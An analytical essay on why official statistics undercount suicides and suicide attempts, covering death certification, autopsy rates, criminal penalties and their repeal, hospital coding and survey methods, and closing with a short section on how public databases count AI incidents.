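A certifier with little information often cannot establish intent. In Israel, researchers took 2,964 deaths from 2005 and 2008 that the authorities had not assigned to a definite cause, and collected the evidence that the ambulance services, hospitals, forensic institute and Tel Aviv police already held about them. They judged 75 of the deaths to be probable suicides. The official count was 180, so it had missed 29% of the total.

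In the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, the authorities had not investigated 58 of 104 unexplained deaths from 1974 to 1978. Reviewers identified 14 of the 104 as unequivocal suicides, which implies an undercount of 12%. If all 58 uninvestigated deaths had also been suicides, the undercount would have been 41%.

Kapusta and colleagues used autopsy rates to study the effect of investigation on recorded suicides in 35 European and Central Asian countries over 29 years. According to Meda and colleagues, the study found that each additional percentage point of deaths autopsied was associated with an estimated 0.38 to 0.48 more recorded suicides per 100,000 people. MedUni Vienna's *Fewer autopsies distorts suicide statistics* (2011) applies the finding to Austria, where the autopsy rate fell from 35% to 17% in 20 years and recorded suicides fell from 2,139 to 1,261 in about 25 years.

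If the association were entirely causal, the drop of 18 percentage points would have reduced recorded suicides by some 570 to 730 a year in a country of about 8.4 million people. That is most of the decline of 878, so the prevention work that the university also credits would explain little of it. The association probably also reflects other differences between countries. The Baltic states and Hungary, for instance, had both high autopsy rates and high suicide rates.

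Schmeckenbecher and colleagues, from Kapusta's group, later found a much weaker link between autopsy rates and suicide rates in national figures from 1982 to 2022. Autopsy rates explained 59% of the variation in suicide rates between countries in the first decade but 3% in the most recent. Over the whole period, each extra percentage point in the autopsy rate was associated with 0.39 more suicides per 100,000 people, but this estimate fell to −0.03 after the researchers adjusted for accidents, drug deaths and undetermined deaths.

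They infer that countries with few autopsies misclassify suicides mainly as accidents and drug deaths, and that officials also record some accidents as suicides. This is a doubtful reading of their results, because misclassification should produce a negative correlation between accidents and suicides, but countries with more accidents had more suicides. Each additional percentage point in the autopsy rate was also associated with 0.72 more accidental deaths per 100,000 people.

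An autopsy establishes the injury more easily than the person's intention. *Accidents and undetermined deaths*, a re-evaluation of deaths in Scandinavia, cites two Danish studies in which autopsies changed the cause of death in about a third of cases but the manner, such as accident or suicide, in only about 4%. Only 2.3% of deaths in Denmark went to a forensic autopsy in 2010, so even a small error rate could leave many other deaths misclassified. But the Danish results suggest that more autopsies alone would not reveal most hidden suicides, so investigators also need to ask about the person's life.

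### A heading for doubtful deaths

Officials who are unwilling to record a death as suicide must record it as something else. After Portugal adopted the ninth revision of the ICD in 1979, the number of deaths in a new category of "controversial cases" rose by between 1,200% and 2,100%. The people in this category resembled people whose deaths were recorded as suicides, and one researcher inferred that Portugal was missing about 30% of its suicides. In Malaysia, recorded suicides and violent deaths of undetermined intent moved in opposite directions from 1966 to 1990, especially after the eighth revision introduced a vague heading for violent deaths.

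These cases are suggestive because certifiers started using the category soon after they received it, but they do not show why certifiers used it. The category is meant for unclear deaths, some of which had previously been misclassified. It can also grow without a fall in recorded suicides. In Taiwan, undetermined deaths rose from 433 in 1971 to 1989 to 7,611 in 1990 to 2007, while recorded suicides rose from 34,230 to 41,785.

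Stigma can make a heading that leaves intent unstated more attractive to a certifier, because it spares the family without stating anything false. In some countries, according to Our World in Data, death certificates do not offer suicide as an option.

### Deaths that safety bodies never hear about

Hospitals and professional bodies keep their own lists of deaths to learn from them, but these can include far fewer deaths than the national statistics. Meda and colleagues describe a comparison of two counts of suicides among US Department of Veterans Affairs patients within a week of leaving an inpatient mental health unit between 2002 and 2014. The national death index listed 222, while the department's root-cause analyses, which are internal inquiries into why a safety event happened, covered 95.

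The reviews were not meant to be a complete count. The department carried them out for only some of the suicides, and the cases were not a random selection, so the gap does not show that hospitals concealed the other deaths. The national index had also placed 13 deaths that the reviewers considered suicides under accidental poisoning or other causes. If those 13 were among the 95, the reviews covered only 82 of the 222.

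In the Netherlands, a national audit committee examines the deaths of women during pregnancy and in the year after birth, so that doctors can improve care. It knew of 20 of the 68 suicides in that period. The researchers treated the national statistics as complete, so the other 48 were deaths that officials had correctly recorded as suicides but nobody had reported to the committee. Of the six filters, disclosure is the one where these deaths were lost. Doctors may have been reluctant to submit a suicide for review, or they may not have thought of it as a maternal death.

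A hospital-based study in Hong Kong identified 74 deaths during pregnancy or within 42 days of delivery between 2000 and 2019. Suicide was the leading cause, with 15 deaths, but the official vital statistics reported none of the 15.

Sometimes records undercount suicides in a group because they lack a fact about the person rather than about the cause of death. Mortality records from 23 American states counted about 24% fewer suicides among veterans than the veterans' and defence departments did, mainly because it was hard to confirm who had served.

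### Whose deaths end up under another heading

In most comparisons, women's suicides are undercounted more than men's. A study of deaths in Poland from 1970 to 2009 put the undercount at 32% to 35% for women and 25% to 29% for men. One reason is that women more often die by poisoning, where intent is harder to establish. A London study of 242 deaths, all from one category of method, found the opposite pattern: coroners gave a verdict other than suicide for half of the men and a quarter of the women.

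In the United States, the share of suicides missing from official figures differs greatly by race. A study of California death certificates from 1966 to 1990 estimated that officials had misclassified 14.9% of suicides among black people and 3.3% among white people. In parts of New York City between 1968 and 1970, official figures underestimated suicides by 80% among black residents and 42% among white residents. Counting every undetermined death from 1999 to 2002 as a suicide, which probably overcorrects, raised the suicide rate by 34.3% for black women and 18.7% for black men.

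Age affects how suicides are recorded among both the young and the old. Reviewers in Newfoundland and Labrador identified 63 suicides among people aged 10 to 19 from 1977 to 1988, but death certificates recorded only 36 of them as suicides. In India, the gap between police records and modelled suicide deaths was widest at ages 15 to 29 and over 60. Evidence about old people elsewhere is less direct, because few studies examine their deaths individually. MedUni Vienna's researchers say that pathologists in Austria almost never autopsy old people. A doctor who expects an elderly patient to die has little reason to ask whether the death was natural.

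### Concealment or honest doubt

The register entry can be the same whether a relative hid evidence, the coroner ignored it, or the coroner never had any. Most studies use only the entry, so their data cannot separate these cases.

Re-examining the files can partly separate the two kinds of coroner. In County Mayo, Ireland, researchers read the coroners' files for 1978 to 1992 and found 220 deaths with what they considered clear evidence of suicide. About a third were missing from the suicide figures, 56 because of miscoding and 16 because nobody had registered them. Dublin's records from 1900 to 1904 contained 29 suicide verdicts and 51 open verdicts, and reviewers judged 28 further deaths to be suicides because the evidence showed that the person had understood and intended the outcome. Honest doubt is a less likely explanation when the file contained such evidence, but it is still possible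 where the coroner needed proof beyond reasonable doubt.

Some of coroners' reluctance to record suicide ended when English law stopped requiring near-certainty, which suggests that they had been following the rule and not only protecting families. But a coroner who wants to spare a family can also rely on a strict rule, and the figures look the same whichever the motive.

The Dutch and American comparisons come closer to isolating the effect of social pressure, because the formal rules were similar but the religion of the dead or the independence of the certifier differed. Still, a Catholic doctor with little information from the family might have been honestly unsure of the cause of death.

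Reviewing files cannot recover what relatives kept out of them. Researchers have to interview the family, ideally with no legal consequence for what it says. Such interviews produced the Kenyan estimate of about four times the official rate. In the Kaniyambadi region of southern India, they gave a rate of 95.2 per 100,000 for 1994 to 1999, nine times the national average. Part of the Indian gap may reflect a truly higher local rate. But at least some families were willing to tell an interviewer about deaths missing from the official figures, so families were not always the ones who had kept those deaths out.

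## What does making suicide a crime do to the figures?

Families in Kenya and southern India told interviewers about suicides that were missing from the official figures. Attempted suicide was a crime in both countries at the time, so a doctor or police officer who heard the same account might have had to act on it. The penalty applies to people who survive, but it also gives relatives and officials a reason to describe a suicide as another kind of death.

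### Where attempted suicide is an offence

Many of these laws are British in origin. Colonial governments used the Indian Penal Code of 1860 as a model across Asia, Africa and the Caribbean, and many countries kept its provision on attempted suicide after independence. Britain decriminalised attempted suicide in 1961.

United for Global Mental Health's *How to Advocate for Suicide Decriminalisation* (2025) lists 24 countries where attempted suicide is still an offence, including Bangladesh, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and Tanzania. Pakistan has since restored its penalty, bringing the total to 25. Lifeline International, a network of crisis lines, also counts 25, along with 27 countries where the law is unclear. Religious law is one reason the law can be unclear. A 2016 review of 192 countries found 25 with a specific law against attempted suicide and ten more where courts might punish an attempt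 under sharia. The usual penalty is one to three years in prison, a fine, or both.

The table draws mainly on the *Policy Position on the Decriminalisation of Attempted Suicide* (2019, updated 2026) from the International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP), which tracks changes in the law and campaigns for repeal.

| Country | Legal position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ireland | No offence since 1993 |
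| Singapore | No offence since 2020 |
| Guyana | No offence since 2022 |
| Ghana, Malaysia | No offence since 2023 |
| India | Restricted from 2018; general offence abolished in 2024 |
| Kenya | High Court ruled the offence unconstitutional in January 2025; Parliament has yet to repeal it |
| Pakistan | Repeal in 2022; a court restored the offence in May 2026, and an appeal is pending |
| Nigeria | Still an offence; the cabinet approved a repeal proposal in August 2026 |
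| Jordan | New offence in 2022 for attempts in public places |

Pakistan's Federal Shariat Court ruled on 18 May 2026, with immediate effect, that repealing the penalty for attempted suicide was contrary to Islam. According to Dawn's *Shariat Court reverses move to decriminalise death by suicide* (2026), the petitioners argued that the penalty deterred people from attempting suicide. The government replied that the repeal had only replaced punishment with treatment.

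### How a penalty changes the record

A family that finds a relative who has survived a suicide attempt has to decide whether to call an ambulance and how to explain the injury. According to IASP, survivors in countries where suicide is a crime describe fearing arrest and a criminal record at both points. If the family stays at home, there is no official record of the attempt.

People who go to hospital after a suicide attempt may tell the doctor that it was an accident. A doctor who doubts this may still write "accident" to avoid a police case. In The News' *Criminalising suicide* (2026), Pakistani psychiatrists said that the restored law obliges hospitals to involve the police.

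The police can then decline to charge the patient or leave the question of intent open. If the patient has died, an open file can delay registration of the death until after the year's statistics are final. *A Study of the Irish System of Recording Suicide Deaths* (Corcoran and Arensman, 2010) found that 12% of undetermined deaths in 2002 missed the routine statistics because of such delays, compared with 4% of suicides. Ireland had abolished its offence nine years earlier, so criminalisation did not cause these delays. More deaths could be missed where police have a reason to leave a file open.

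Nobody can prosecute a person who has died, but the family may still face stigma or a dispute over the will. WHO notes that certifiers may therefore record the death as an accident, as undetermined or as having an unknown cause, which lowers the national suicide total.

In Ireland, the Coroners Act of 1962 barred coroners from holding anyone criminally liable for their own death, which ruled out a verdict of suicide while suicide was a crime. The Irish Times' *Confusion over legislation means real suicide rate is still unknown* quotes John Connolly of the Irish Association of Suicidology, who thought the real rate before 1993 was probably twice the official one. Mental Health Reform's *Suicide Reporting Briefing Note* (2025) reports that Irish coroners still need proof beyond reasonable doubt for a suicide verdict, a standard that dates from when suicide was a crime.

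Many countries that criminalise suicide rarely prosecute anyone. IASP argues that the threat of prosecution alone discourages honest reporting, but acknowledges that researchers have little direct evidence on how an unenforced law affects the data.

### Two predictions about repeal

Supporters and opponents of these laws predict different effects from repeal, but either effect would raise the number of recorded cases. Repeal should increase the share of cases that officials record if the penalty suppresses reporting, and the number of actual cases if the penalty deters people.

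An early comparison by the psychologist David Lester shows the difficulty. It covered Canada, England and Wales, Finland, Hong Kong, Ireland, New Zealand and Sweden, in the five years before and after each repeal. Lew, Lester and colleagues (2022), in *Decriminalizing suicide attempt in the 21st century*, report that the average suicide rate rose from 9.66 to 11.24 per 100,000, an increase of 16%. At least three combinations of changes would produce that result, if we assume for illustration that officials had recorded 70% of suicides before repeal:

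| What repeal did | True suicides | Share recorded | Recorded suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended a fear of reporting | No change | 70% to 81% | Up 16% |
| Removed a deterrent | Up 16% | 70% throughout | Up 16% |
| Encouraged people to seek help and to report | Down 10% | 70% to 90% | Up 16% |

In the last case, repeal would have prevented a tenth of suicides, but the official figures would make it look harmful. (A rise in reported AI incidents after a law protecting the people who report them would need the same care.)

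Lester's comparison also had no control group of countries that kept their laws. Sweden repealed its law in 1864 and Ireland in 1993, so the rates may have been rising for many unrelated reasons. Separate studies of Canada and New Zealand found no increase. IASP lists Sweden among the countries without an increase, but Lew and colleagues write that its rate rose.

### India before and after 2018

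Section 309 of the Indian Penal Code punished attempted suicide with a fine or imprisonment. In 2008 the Law Commission of India concluded that it was unjust to punish people who had already suffered so much. Parliament later kept the section but limited it through section 115 of the Mental Healthcare Act 2017, which took effect in 2018. Section 115 requires officials to presume that a person who attempts suicide is under severe stress, and requires the state to offer care.

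Section 309 therefore stayed in the penal code for six more years. A new code, the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, replaced the old one in July 2024. It dropped the general offence of attempting suicide but kept a narrower one, for attempts intended to force or stop an official's action.

India is a useful test because its suicide statistics come from the police, who also enforced the offence. The National Crime Records Bureau compiles them each year, and they fall well short of other estimates. WHO recommends that countries which publish suicides as crime statistics move them to their health statistics.

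*Decriminalizing suicide* (Ganguli, Singh and Das, 2025) compared the bureau's figures for 35 states and territories before and after the 2017 Act took effect, using data from 2001 to 2020. Nationally, the recorded rate after the change was 1.04 times what the model predicted without it, but the confidence interval ran from 0.51 to 2.11, so the true effect could have been anything from a halving to a doubling. In the less developed states the ratio was 1.86, with an interval from 1.03 to 3.36, and the increase was concentrated among men.

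A more basic problem is that the model includes a separate term for each year, to absorb anything that affected the whole country in that year. The law changed across the whole country at once, so those terms absorb its effect too, and the estimate depends on which years the model treats as its baseline. The period after the change was also short, and it ended in the first year of the pandemic.

Ganguli and colleagues suggest several explanations for the increase in the less developed states, including poor access to mental health care, the end of the penalty and more complete recording. To test the last explanation, they looked at accidental deaths and homicides, which should have fallen if police had been recording suicides under those headings. They report in their results that both fell significantly in the less developed states, but in their limitations that both rose. They interpret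 each result as evidence of better recording. The test can't support that conclusion until they establish which result is correct.

Police totals also reveal little about how doctors recorded attempts. If a hospital recorded an attempt as an accident and never called the police, the case would be missing from the bureau's figures both before and after 2018. Researchers could examine doctors' recording directly by comparing how often hospital notes from before and after the Act attributed similar injuries to accidents.

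### Countries with and without the offence

A further problem with comparing countries is that many of their suicide rates are estimates. *Criminalisation of suicide and suicide rates* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2022) compared 171 countries and territories in 2012, 23 of which had a law against attempted suicide. It adjusted for religion, unemployment and the Human Development Index, a UN measure of income, education and life expectancy.

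Countries with a law against suicide had suicide rates about 34% higher (assuming the published model used natural logarithms), but the interval ran from 4% lower to 84% higher, so the difference was not statistically significant. Among women, rates were 49% higher, which was significant. This difference was concentrated in non-Muslim countries and in less developed ones. Among the most developed countries, those with a law had lower rates, especially for men, but the only countries in that group with a law were Brunei, Cyprus, Qatar and Singapore.

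IASP describes these results more firmly, writing that the laws were associated with higher suicide rates and that no study has found a protective effect. Wu and colleagues warn that differences between countries may not hold for individuals and that a single year of data cannot show cause and effect. They also argue that under-reporting probably hides part of the harm, because countries with such laws may miss more suicides.

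Lew and colleagues reached a different result when they compared 20 countries that criminalise attempted suicide with 20 that do not, matched by region and main religion, from 2000 to 2019. The countries with a law had lower rates throughout. Their average fell 20%, from 10.7 to 8.6 per 100,000, while the other group's published rates fell 32%, from 17.2 to 11.6. The researchers concluded that the evidence could not establish whether the laws help or harm. The comparison group is also doubtful, since it includes Afghanistan, Maldives, and Trinidad and Tobago, which are all on United for Global Mental Health's 2025 list of countries where attempted suicide is a crime.

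Part of the disagreement may come from the data. Both teams used WHO's age-standardised rates, but evidently from different editions, and the figures for the same countries in the same year differ greatly:

| Country | Rate for 2012 in Wu and colleagues | Rate for 2012 in Lew and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tanzania | 24.9 | 8.5 |
| South Sudan | 19.8 | 6.7 |
| Myanmar | 13.1 | 3.5 |
| Ghana | 3.1 | 13.0 |
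| Average of the 18 countries with a law in both studies | 13.3 | 9.5 |

If a criminal penalty caused families and doctors to hide suicides, that might have little effect on a rate that WHO had modelled partly from other countries' data. Comparisons of such rates therefore cannot show how much the law suppresses reporting, and they are also weak evidence about whether it deters suicide.

### Ireland and Singapore

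Ireland's 1993 repeal of the law against suicide is the clearest case of a change in how deaths were recorded. *Suicide shall cease to be a crime* (Osman, Parnell and Haley, 2017) analysed 10,353 suicides from 1970 to 2000. It found no significant change in recorded suicides after the repeal, but a significant fall in undetermined deaths. IASP interprets this as better recording.

If coroners and statisticians had simply moved deaths from undetermined to suicide, recorded suicides should have risen by the same number, but they did not. True suicides might have fallen at the same time, or the deaths might have gone under another heading. After an inquest, the Irish statistics office asked the police for their own opinion on intent, and in 2002 it recorded a suicide in 485 of the 495 deaths that police thought were suicides. If the police were already giving such opinions before 1993, the ban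 on suicide verdicts would have distorted the statistics less than it distorted the coroners' findings.

CodeBlue's *WHO* (2023) describes a WHO case study in which suicides in Singapore fell by 45%, from 304 to 166, in the nine months after the country repealed its law against attempted suicide. But the Samaritans of Singapore, a suicide prevention charity, later reported 452 suicides for all of 2020, up from 400 in 2019. For both figures to be right, 286 people would have had to die by suicide in the last three months of the year. The nine-month count was probably incomplete, perhaps because coroners had not finished their investigations. The pandemic makes even the full-year change hard to attribute to the law.

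### Evidence that could separate the predictions

To tell whether repeal changed the number of suicides or only how deaths were recorded, researchers can count all deaths from injury, whatever the recorded intent. That total stays the same if certifiers merely move deaths from accident to suicide and rises if more people die by suicide, although a change in road deaths could obscure the difference. Hospitals can make a similar comparison by counting all patients with injuries that often result from a suicide attempt, including those recorded as accidents.

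Interviewing bereaved families in the same districts before and after a repeal would give a more direct measure. Researchers would check what share of the suicides the families described appeared in the official record. A rise in that share would show better recording, while a rise in the number of suicides described would suggest more deaths. Families would need to trust that their answers were confidential, because otherwise the repeal might make them more open with the interviewers too.

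Comparisons with neighbouring countries that keep the offence can help to rule out regional trends. Pakistan may allow a second comparison, because its penalty ended in 2022 and returned in 2026. If recorded suicides rose after the penalty ended and fell after it returned, coincidence would be less likely. But the law could produce that pattern by changing the number of suicides or only the number recorded, so researchers would still need interviews or injury data to tell which.

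## Why are suicide attempts counted worse than deaths?

Repealing the penalty for attempting suicide makes it safer to report an attempt, but it does not oblige anyone to report one. Most countries require someone to register every death, and an unexpected death usually leads to an official investigation. Generally, no one has to register an attempt that the person survives, so researchers depend on hospital files, surveys and, where attempting suicide is a crime, the police.

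Each source of data on suicide attempts misses different people. Police files leave out anyone whose family kept the police away, and hospital records include only people who seek treatment. Surveys reach more people, but some do not answer and others do not tell the truth.

WHO's *Practice manual for establishing and maintaining surveillance systems for suicide attempts* (2016) estimates that there are more than 20 attempts for each suicide. At that ratio, WHO's figure of 727,000 suicides for 2021 would mean more than 14.5 million attempts that year. The ratio dates from a 2014 report and is only a rough guide, since it depends on what counts as an attempt and whose answers are included.

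### What reaches a hospital

Researchers often compare self-harm to an iceberg, with deaths and hospital cases above the water and most other cases below it. *Incidence of suicide, hospital-presenting non-fatal self-harm* (Geulayov et al., 2018) estimated the relative sizes of these groups among 12- to 17-year-olds in England by combining national death statistics and records from five hospitals for 2011 to 2013 with a 2015 survey of 5,506 school pupils.

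| Group | Suicides | Attended hospital after self-harm | Reported self-harm in the community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boys aged 12–14 | 1 | 109 | 3,067 |
| Girls aged 12–14 | 1 | 1,255 | 21,995 |
| Boys aged 15–17 | 1 | 120 | 838 |
| Girls aged 15–17 | 1 | 919 | 6,406 |

These ratios are far higher than WHO's, partly because they include self-harm without intent to die. The ratios for children aged 12 to 14 are based on only 38 of the 171 deaths, so a few different decisions by coroners would change them considerably.

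Dividing the hospital column by the community column suggests that about 14% of the older teenagers who harmed themselves reached a hospital, compared with 6% of the younger girls and 4% of the younger boys. The mix of methods also differed, with poisoning accounting for 71% of hospital cases but no more than 11% of cases in the school survey.

Few countries systematically count even the cases that reach hospital. Ireland has a national registry of emergency department visits for self-harm, which *Comparing times of self-harm presentations to hospital emergency departments* describes as unique in the world. Most low- and middle-income countries have no hospital-based system, although India and Jamaica have started local registries.

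England relies on a few hospitals that collect their own data on self-harm. *Incidence and general hospital costs of self-harm across England* applied 2013 rates from five hospitals in Oxford, Manchester and Derby to the whole population and estimated about 228,000 hospital visits. Routine hospital statistics are a poor substitute because they tend to miss around 40% to 50% of visits for self-harm, according to *Community Outpatient Psychotherapy Engagement Service for Self-harm (COPESS)*.

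WHO's *Strengthening surveillance of suicide and self-harm* recommends collecting good data from several representative places over poor data from a whole country. For remote communities, it suggests interviewing people such as school principals, who may know of cases that never reached a clinic, and checking their accounts against health and police records.

### How an attempt becomes an accident

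A hospital visit is counted in the self-harm statistics only if someone records that the injury was deliberate. A nurse or doctor takes notes on the patient's account, and a clinician or coder then chooses the ICD code for a deliberate, accidental or undetermined injury.

If the notes do not mention intent, the coder records an accident. The American code list, as reproduced in Skyscape's *Event of undetermined intent (Y21-Y33)*, reserves the undetermined category for records that specifically state that intent could not be determined. English coders apply a similar default to a coroner's narrative conclusion, but a coroner has had months to investigate, while a hospital note may rest on a short conversation with a frightened patient.

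*Multi-site medical record review for validation of intentional self-harm coding* lists several reasons why emergency departments find it hard to establish intent: staff depend on what patients say about their intentions, visits are short, the crisis may already have passed, and stigma discourages patients and coders. WHO adds that some patients are unsure whether they meant to die, and that insurance policies which exclude suicide attempts give people another reason not to disclose them. Its manual therefore asks hospitals to count all intentional self-harm, whatever the suicidal intent.

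Two records of the same hospital visit can disagree about whether it involved self-harm. Mars, Cornish and colleagues (2016), in *Using Data Linkage to Investigate Inconsistent Reporting of Self-Harm and Questionnaire Non-Response*, linked data from a study of children born in south-west England in the early 1990s to their hospital files. Of the 41 young people admitted to hospital for self-harm, two-thirds had no emergency department record of self-harm, although nearly all the admissions had come through that department.

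Researchers can recover some of the missing cases. Mars and colleagues counted poisonings coded as accidental as self-harm, because hospitals often use those codes for self-harm and truly accidental poisoning is unusual in adolescents. This will have included a few real accidents. In New South Wales, Australia, *Self-harm in 5-to-24 year olds* used the notes staff made when patients arrived to find self-harm that had been diagnosed only as an injury or a mental health condition.

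Coding is more accurate in some places than in others. *Predicting and differentiating accidental and self-harm drug poisonings using health records data* cites earlier research that supports the accuracy of self-harm poisoning codes in the American health systems it studied. But even when nearly all the cases a hospital codes as self-harm are correct, other cases of self-harm can be recorded under a different code.

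### Who is listening when people answer

Surveys can reach people who never went to hospital, but the answers depend on how private the respondents feel. To test this, Turner, Ku and colleagues (1998) randomly assigned 1,690 respondents to the 1995 National Survey of Adolescent Males in the United States to either a paper questionnaire or a computer that played the questions aloud and stored the answers. The computer group was at least three times as likely to report sex between males, injecting drugs, and sexual contact with people who inject drugs.

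Because the teenagers who used the computer were chosen at random, the two groups should have behaved alike, so the difference must lie in what they were willing to report. Education Week's *Survey Method Unveils More Risky Behavior* (1998) reports that the groups gave very similar answers about less stigmatised behaviour. Laura Lindberg, one of the researchers, suggested that teenagers thought other people were less likely to read an answer stored in a computer.

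The published summary does not mention suicide, so the threefold difference may not carry over to suicide attempts. Computers also do not always increase reporting. A 1996 experiment with 368 pupils in Minnesota, *An Evaluation of Computer-Assisted Self-Interviews in a School Setting*, included questions about self-harm and found that pupils reported more of most behaviours on paper than on computers. Among pupils using computers, those who sat closest to others reported least. Privacy seems to explain both results better than the technology does.

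Mars and colleagues cite a review that found adolescents reported suicide attempts two to three times as often when their answers were anonymous. Comparing different surveys cannot establish that anonymity was the reason, because the respondents differ too. Deming, Harris and colleagues (2021) avoided that problem in *Inconsistencies in Self-Reports of Suicidal Ideation and Attempts Across Assessment Methods* by questioning the same people by phone, face to face, on a questionnaire and in a confidential survey sealed in an envelope.

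In the first sample, 35 adults had told the phone interviewer about suicidal thoughts. Eight of them (22.9%) reported a suicide attempt on the phone, but 14 (40%) reported one in the laboratory. The same 14 people reported an attempt in the interview, on the questionnaire and in the sealed survey, so anonymity cannot be the whole explanation. The interview question also defined an attempt more fully than the phone question did.

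The second sample, of 169 veterans, gave more support to the idea that anonymity encourages disclosure. Of the 123 who denied an attempt in the face-to-face interview, 11 reported one in the sealed survey, while only one person reported an attempt in the interview but denied it in the survey. Very few respondents in either sample said they had deliberately answered inaccurately.

### Asking without learning who said yes

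A list experiment gives respondents more privacy than a sealed envelope, because nobody can tell what any one person answered. The researcher randomly divides respondents into two groups. One group sees a list of ordinary statements, such as "I have stayed overnight in hospital", and the other sees the same list plus the sensitive statement. Respondents say only how many statements are true of them.

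Suppose that 1,000 people see four ordinary statements and report an average of 1.50. Another 1,000 see the same four plus "I have attempted suicide", and their average is 1.56. Since chance made the groups alike, the extra statement must account for the difference:

estimated share = 1.56 − 1.50 = 0.06, or 6%

The method assumes that people count honestly and that the added statement does not change how they count the others. It does not protect anyone for whom every statement is true, so the researcher needs ordinary statements that are rarely all true of the same person.

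The main drawback is low precision. If individual counts have a standard deviation of 1, which is plausible for a short list, the 95% confidence interval around that 6% runs from about −3% to 15%. Asking the same 2,000 people directly would give a margin of error of about one percentage point if everyone answered truthfully. The list experiment would need nearly 80,000 people in each group to match that. Researchers can improve the precision by using two lists, so that each person sees the sensitive statement on one and serves as a comparison on the other.

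*Exposure to wartime sexual violence in Bosnia and Herzegovina* used a list experiment to estimate that 2.4% of respondents had personally experienced such violence, with an interval from −5.4% to 10.2%. The estimate did not differ significantly from the answers to direct questions, but the interval was so wide that the experiment could have missed a large amount of concealment.

Such methods are easier to test on abortion than on suicide attempts, because researchers can compare survey answers about abortion with outside totals, and suicide attempts have no comparable total. Turner and colleagues cite an estimate that face-to-face interviews captured only 35% of abortions in the United States.

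*Can you repeat the question?* reports mixed evidence on whether list experiments produce more accurate answers, even for abortion and other sensitive subjects, and notes that counting the statements is extra work for respondents.

### Asking the same people again

People often change their answers about their past. Mars and colleagues followed 589 teenagers who reported self-harm at 16, and summarised earlier studies that repeated a question about suicide attempts. *Who and what retrospective risk assessments miss* compared adolescents' reports of suicidal thoughts at the time with what they later remembered or were willing to say.

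| People who first said yes | Asked again | Share who then said no |
|---|---|---|
| 589 English teenagers, about self-harm | Two years later | 35% |
| 274 Dutch adults, about a suicide attempt | Two years later | 23% |
| 45 German teenagers and young adults, about a suicide attempt | Four years later | 33% |
| 48 adolescents, about suicidal thoughts | In a follow-up survey | 42% |

Concealment is only one explanation. The English teenagers who withdrew their answers were less likely to be depressed than those who gave the same answer twice, and fewer of them had earlier reported suicidal intent (21% compared with 40%). They may have forgotten a minor episode or come to see it differently, or their first answer may have been wrong.

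Independent hospital records can show which answer is more accurate, but they cover only the few people who reached a hospital. Mars and colleagues found records of 15 hospital visits for self-harm from before the questionnaire at age 16, and the teenagers had left out three of them (20%, with a confidence interval of 4% to 48%). In a Danish study of 243 patients, seven attempts in the hospital records were missing from the patients' accounts, and nine patients reported attempts that were missing from the records.

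Only 52% of those who received the questionnaire at age 16 returned it. Among people with linked records, hospital admission for self-harm was more common in those who had not completed it (2.0%) than in those who had (1.2%), though the difference could be due to chance.

Researchers can use contradictory answers to estimate a range for the true share of people who have attempted suicide. *The Youth Aware of Mental Health program in Australian Secondary Schools* reports that 42 of 550 pupils (7.6%) said at the start of a trial that they had ever attempted suicide. Five others later reported attempts that must have happened before the trial, and nine of the original 42 later said that they had never made one. The true share at the start could therefore have been between 6.0% and 8.5%, without allowing for pupils who concealed an attempt every time.

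### When "yes" is the wrong answer

Surveys can also count too many attempts. In *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors*, Millner, Lee and Nock (2015) asked American adults, some recruited through adverts for a survey on suicidal thoughts, a single yes-or-no question about suicide attempts, then asked for a description of what had happened. Trained coders counted it as an attempt only if the person had done something potentially lethal with some intention of dying.

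Of the 449 people who answered yes and could be classified, 48 (10.7%) had not made an attempt by that definition. Of the 782 who answered no, 50 (6.4%) had made one. The errors almost cancelled out, so the number of people who reported an attempt (449) was close to the number who had made one (451), although 98 answers were wrong.

In the general population the errors would be less likely to cancel out, because far more people could wrongly say yes. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 people have attempted suicide and that 89% of them say so, as in this study. That gives 267 correct reports. If just 2% of the other 9,700 wrongly say yes, they add 194, and the survey finds 461 attempts where there were 300. (The share was 6% in the study, but many of its participants had thought about suicide.)

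Real surveys can contain errors of this size. In a US survey of 5,877 people, 268 reported a suicide attempt, but 112 of them (42%) said in answer to a later question that they had not intended to die. Whether those 112 reports are errors depends on the definition of an attempt, because a hospital following WHO's manual would count anyone who came for treatment after deliberate self-harm, whether or not they intended to die.

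Clearer questions reduce both wrong "yes" answers and wrong "no" answers about suicide attempts. When Millner and colleagues defined an attempt in the question and offered separate answers for attempts that the person or someone else had stopped, wrong "yes" answers fell from 10.7% to 4.8% and wrong "no" answers fell from 6.4% to 4.2%.

False positives also complicate the choice between survey methods. Researchers usually judge a list experiment by whether it gives a higher figure than direct questions, a rule that *Can a List Experiment Improve Validity of Abortion Measurement?* calls "more is better". The rule is reasonable when concealment is the only serious error. But someone who misunderstands the term "suicide attempt" will also make that mistake when answering a list, and a higher figure may include more such mistakes.

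### A range instead of a number

In the study that Mars and colleagues used, the amount of self-harm recorded for the same people depended heavily on the source. Among 2,363 young people with linked records who completed the questionnaire at 16, hospital files showed 15 visits for self-harm, while 419 participants (17.7%) reported having harmed themselves. The first figure measures treatment and the second measures what teenagers were willing to call self-harm on a form, so neither is a mistake.

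There is no firm official count of a harm that nobody has to record and that is known mainly to people with reasons to keep quiet. Estimates vary with who asks, how they ask and what they count. Many harms from AI systems may be of this kind.

The same uncertainty affects trends. According to *A Self-Harm Awareness Training Module for School Staff*, the share of 15-year-olds in England who reported ever harming themselves rose from 22% in 2014 to 25% in 2018 and 34% in a later survey. More teenagers may be harming themselves, or more may be willing to say so. Hospital figures cannot settle which, because teenagers may also have become more willing to tell a doctor.

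## Who counts AI incidents, and what do the counts leave out?

Most AI incidents, like suicide attempts, do not have to be registered. The largest public counts come from volunteers who submit news stories and from software that scans the news. A few laws require some developers to report the most serious incidents to a regulator, but the public sees almost none of these reports.

### The public collections

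Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018, hoping to give AI firms a shared accident record like aviation's, as McGregor (2026) recounts in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*. Anyone can submit a report. Most submissions are news articles, though some are court filings, academic papers or social media posts, and human editors decide which describe a distinct incident. By the spring of 2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Of these, 4,932 (84%) came from 123 named contributors, most of whom submit what they happen to read, so the record depends heavily on their reading habits.

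The OECD's monitor draws on the news service Event Registry, which processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the roughly 1,000 events a day that involve AI into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The OECD gives two different figures for the number of incidents and hazards this produces each day, about 10 and about 30.

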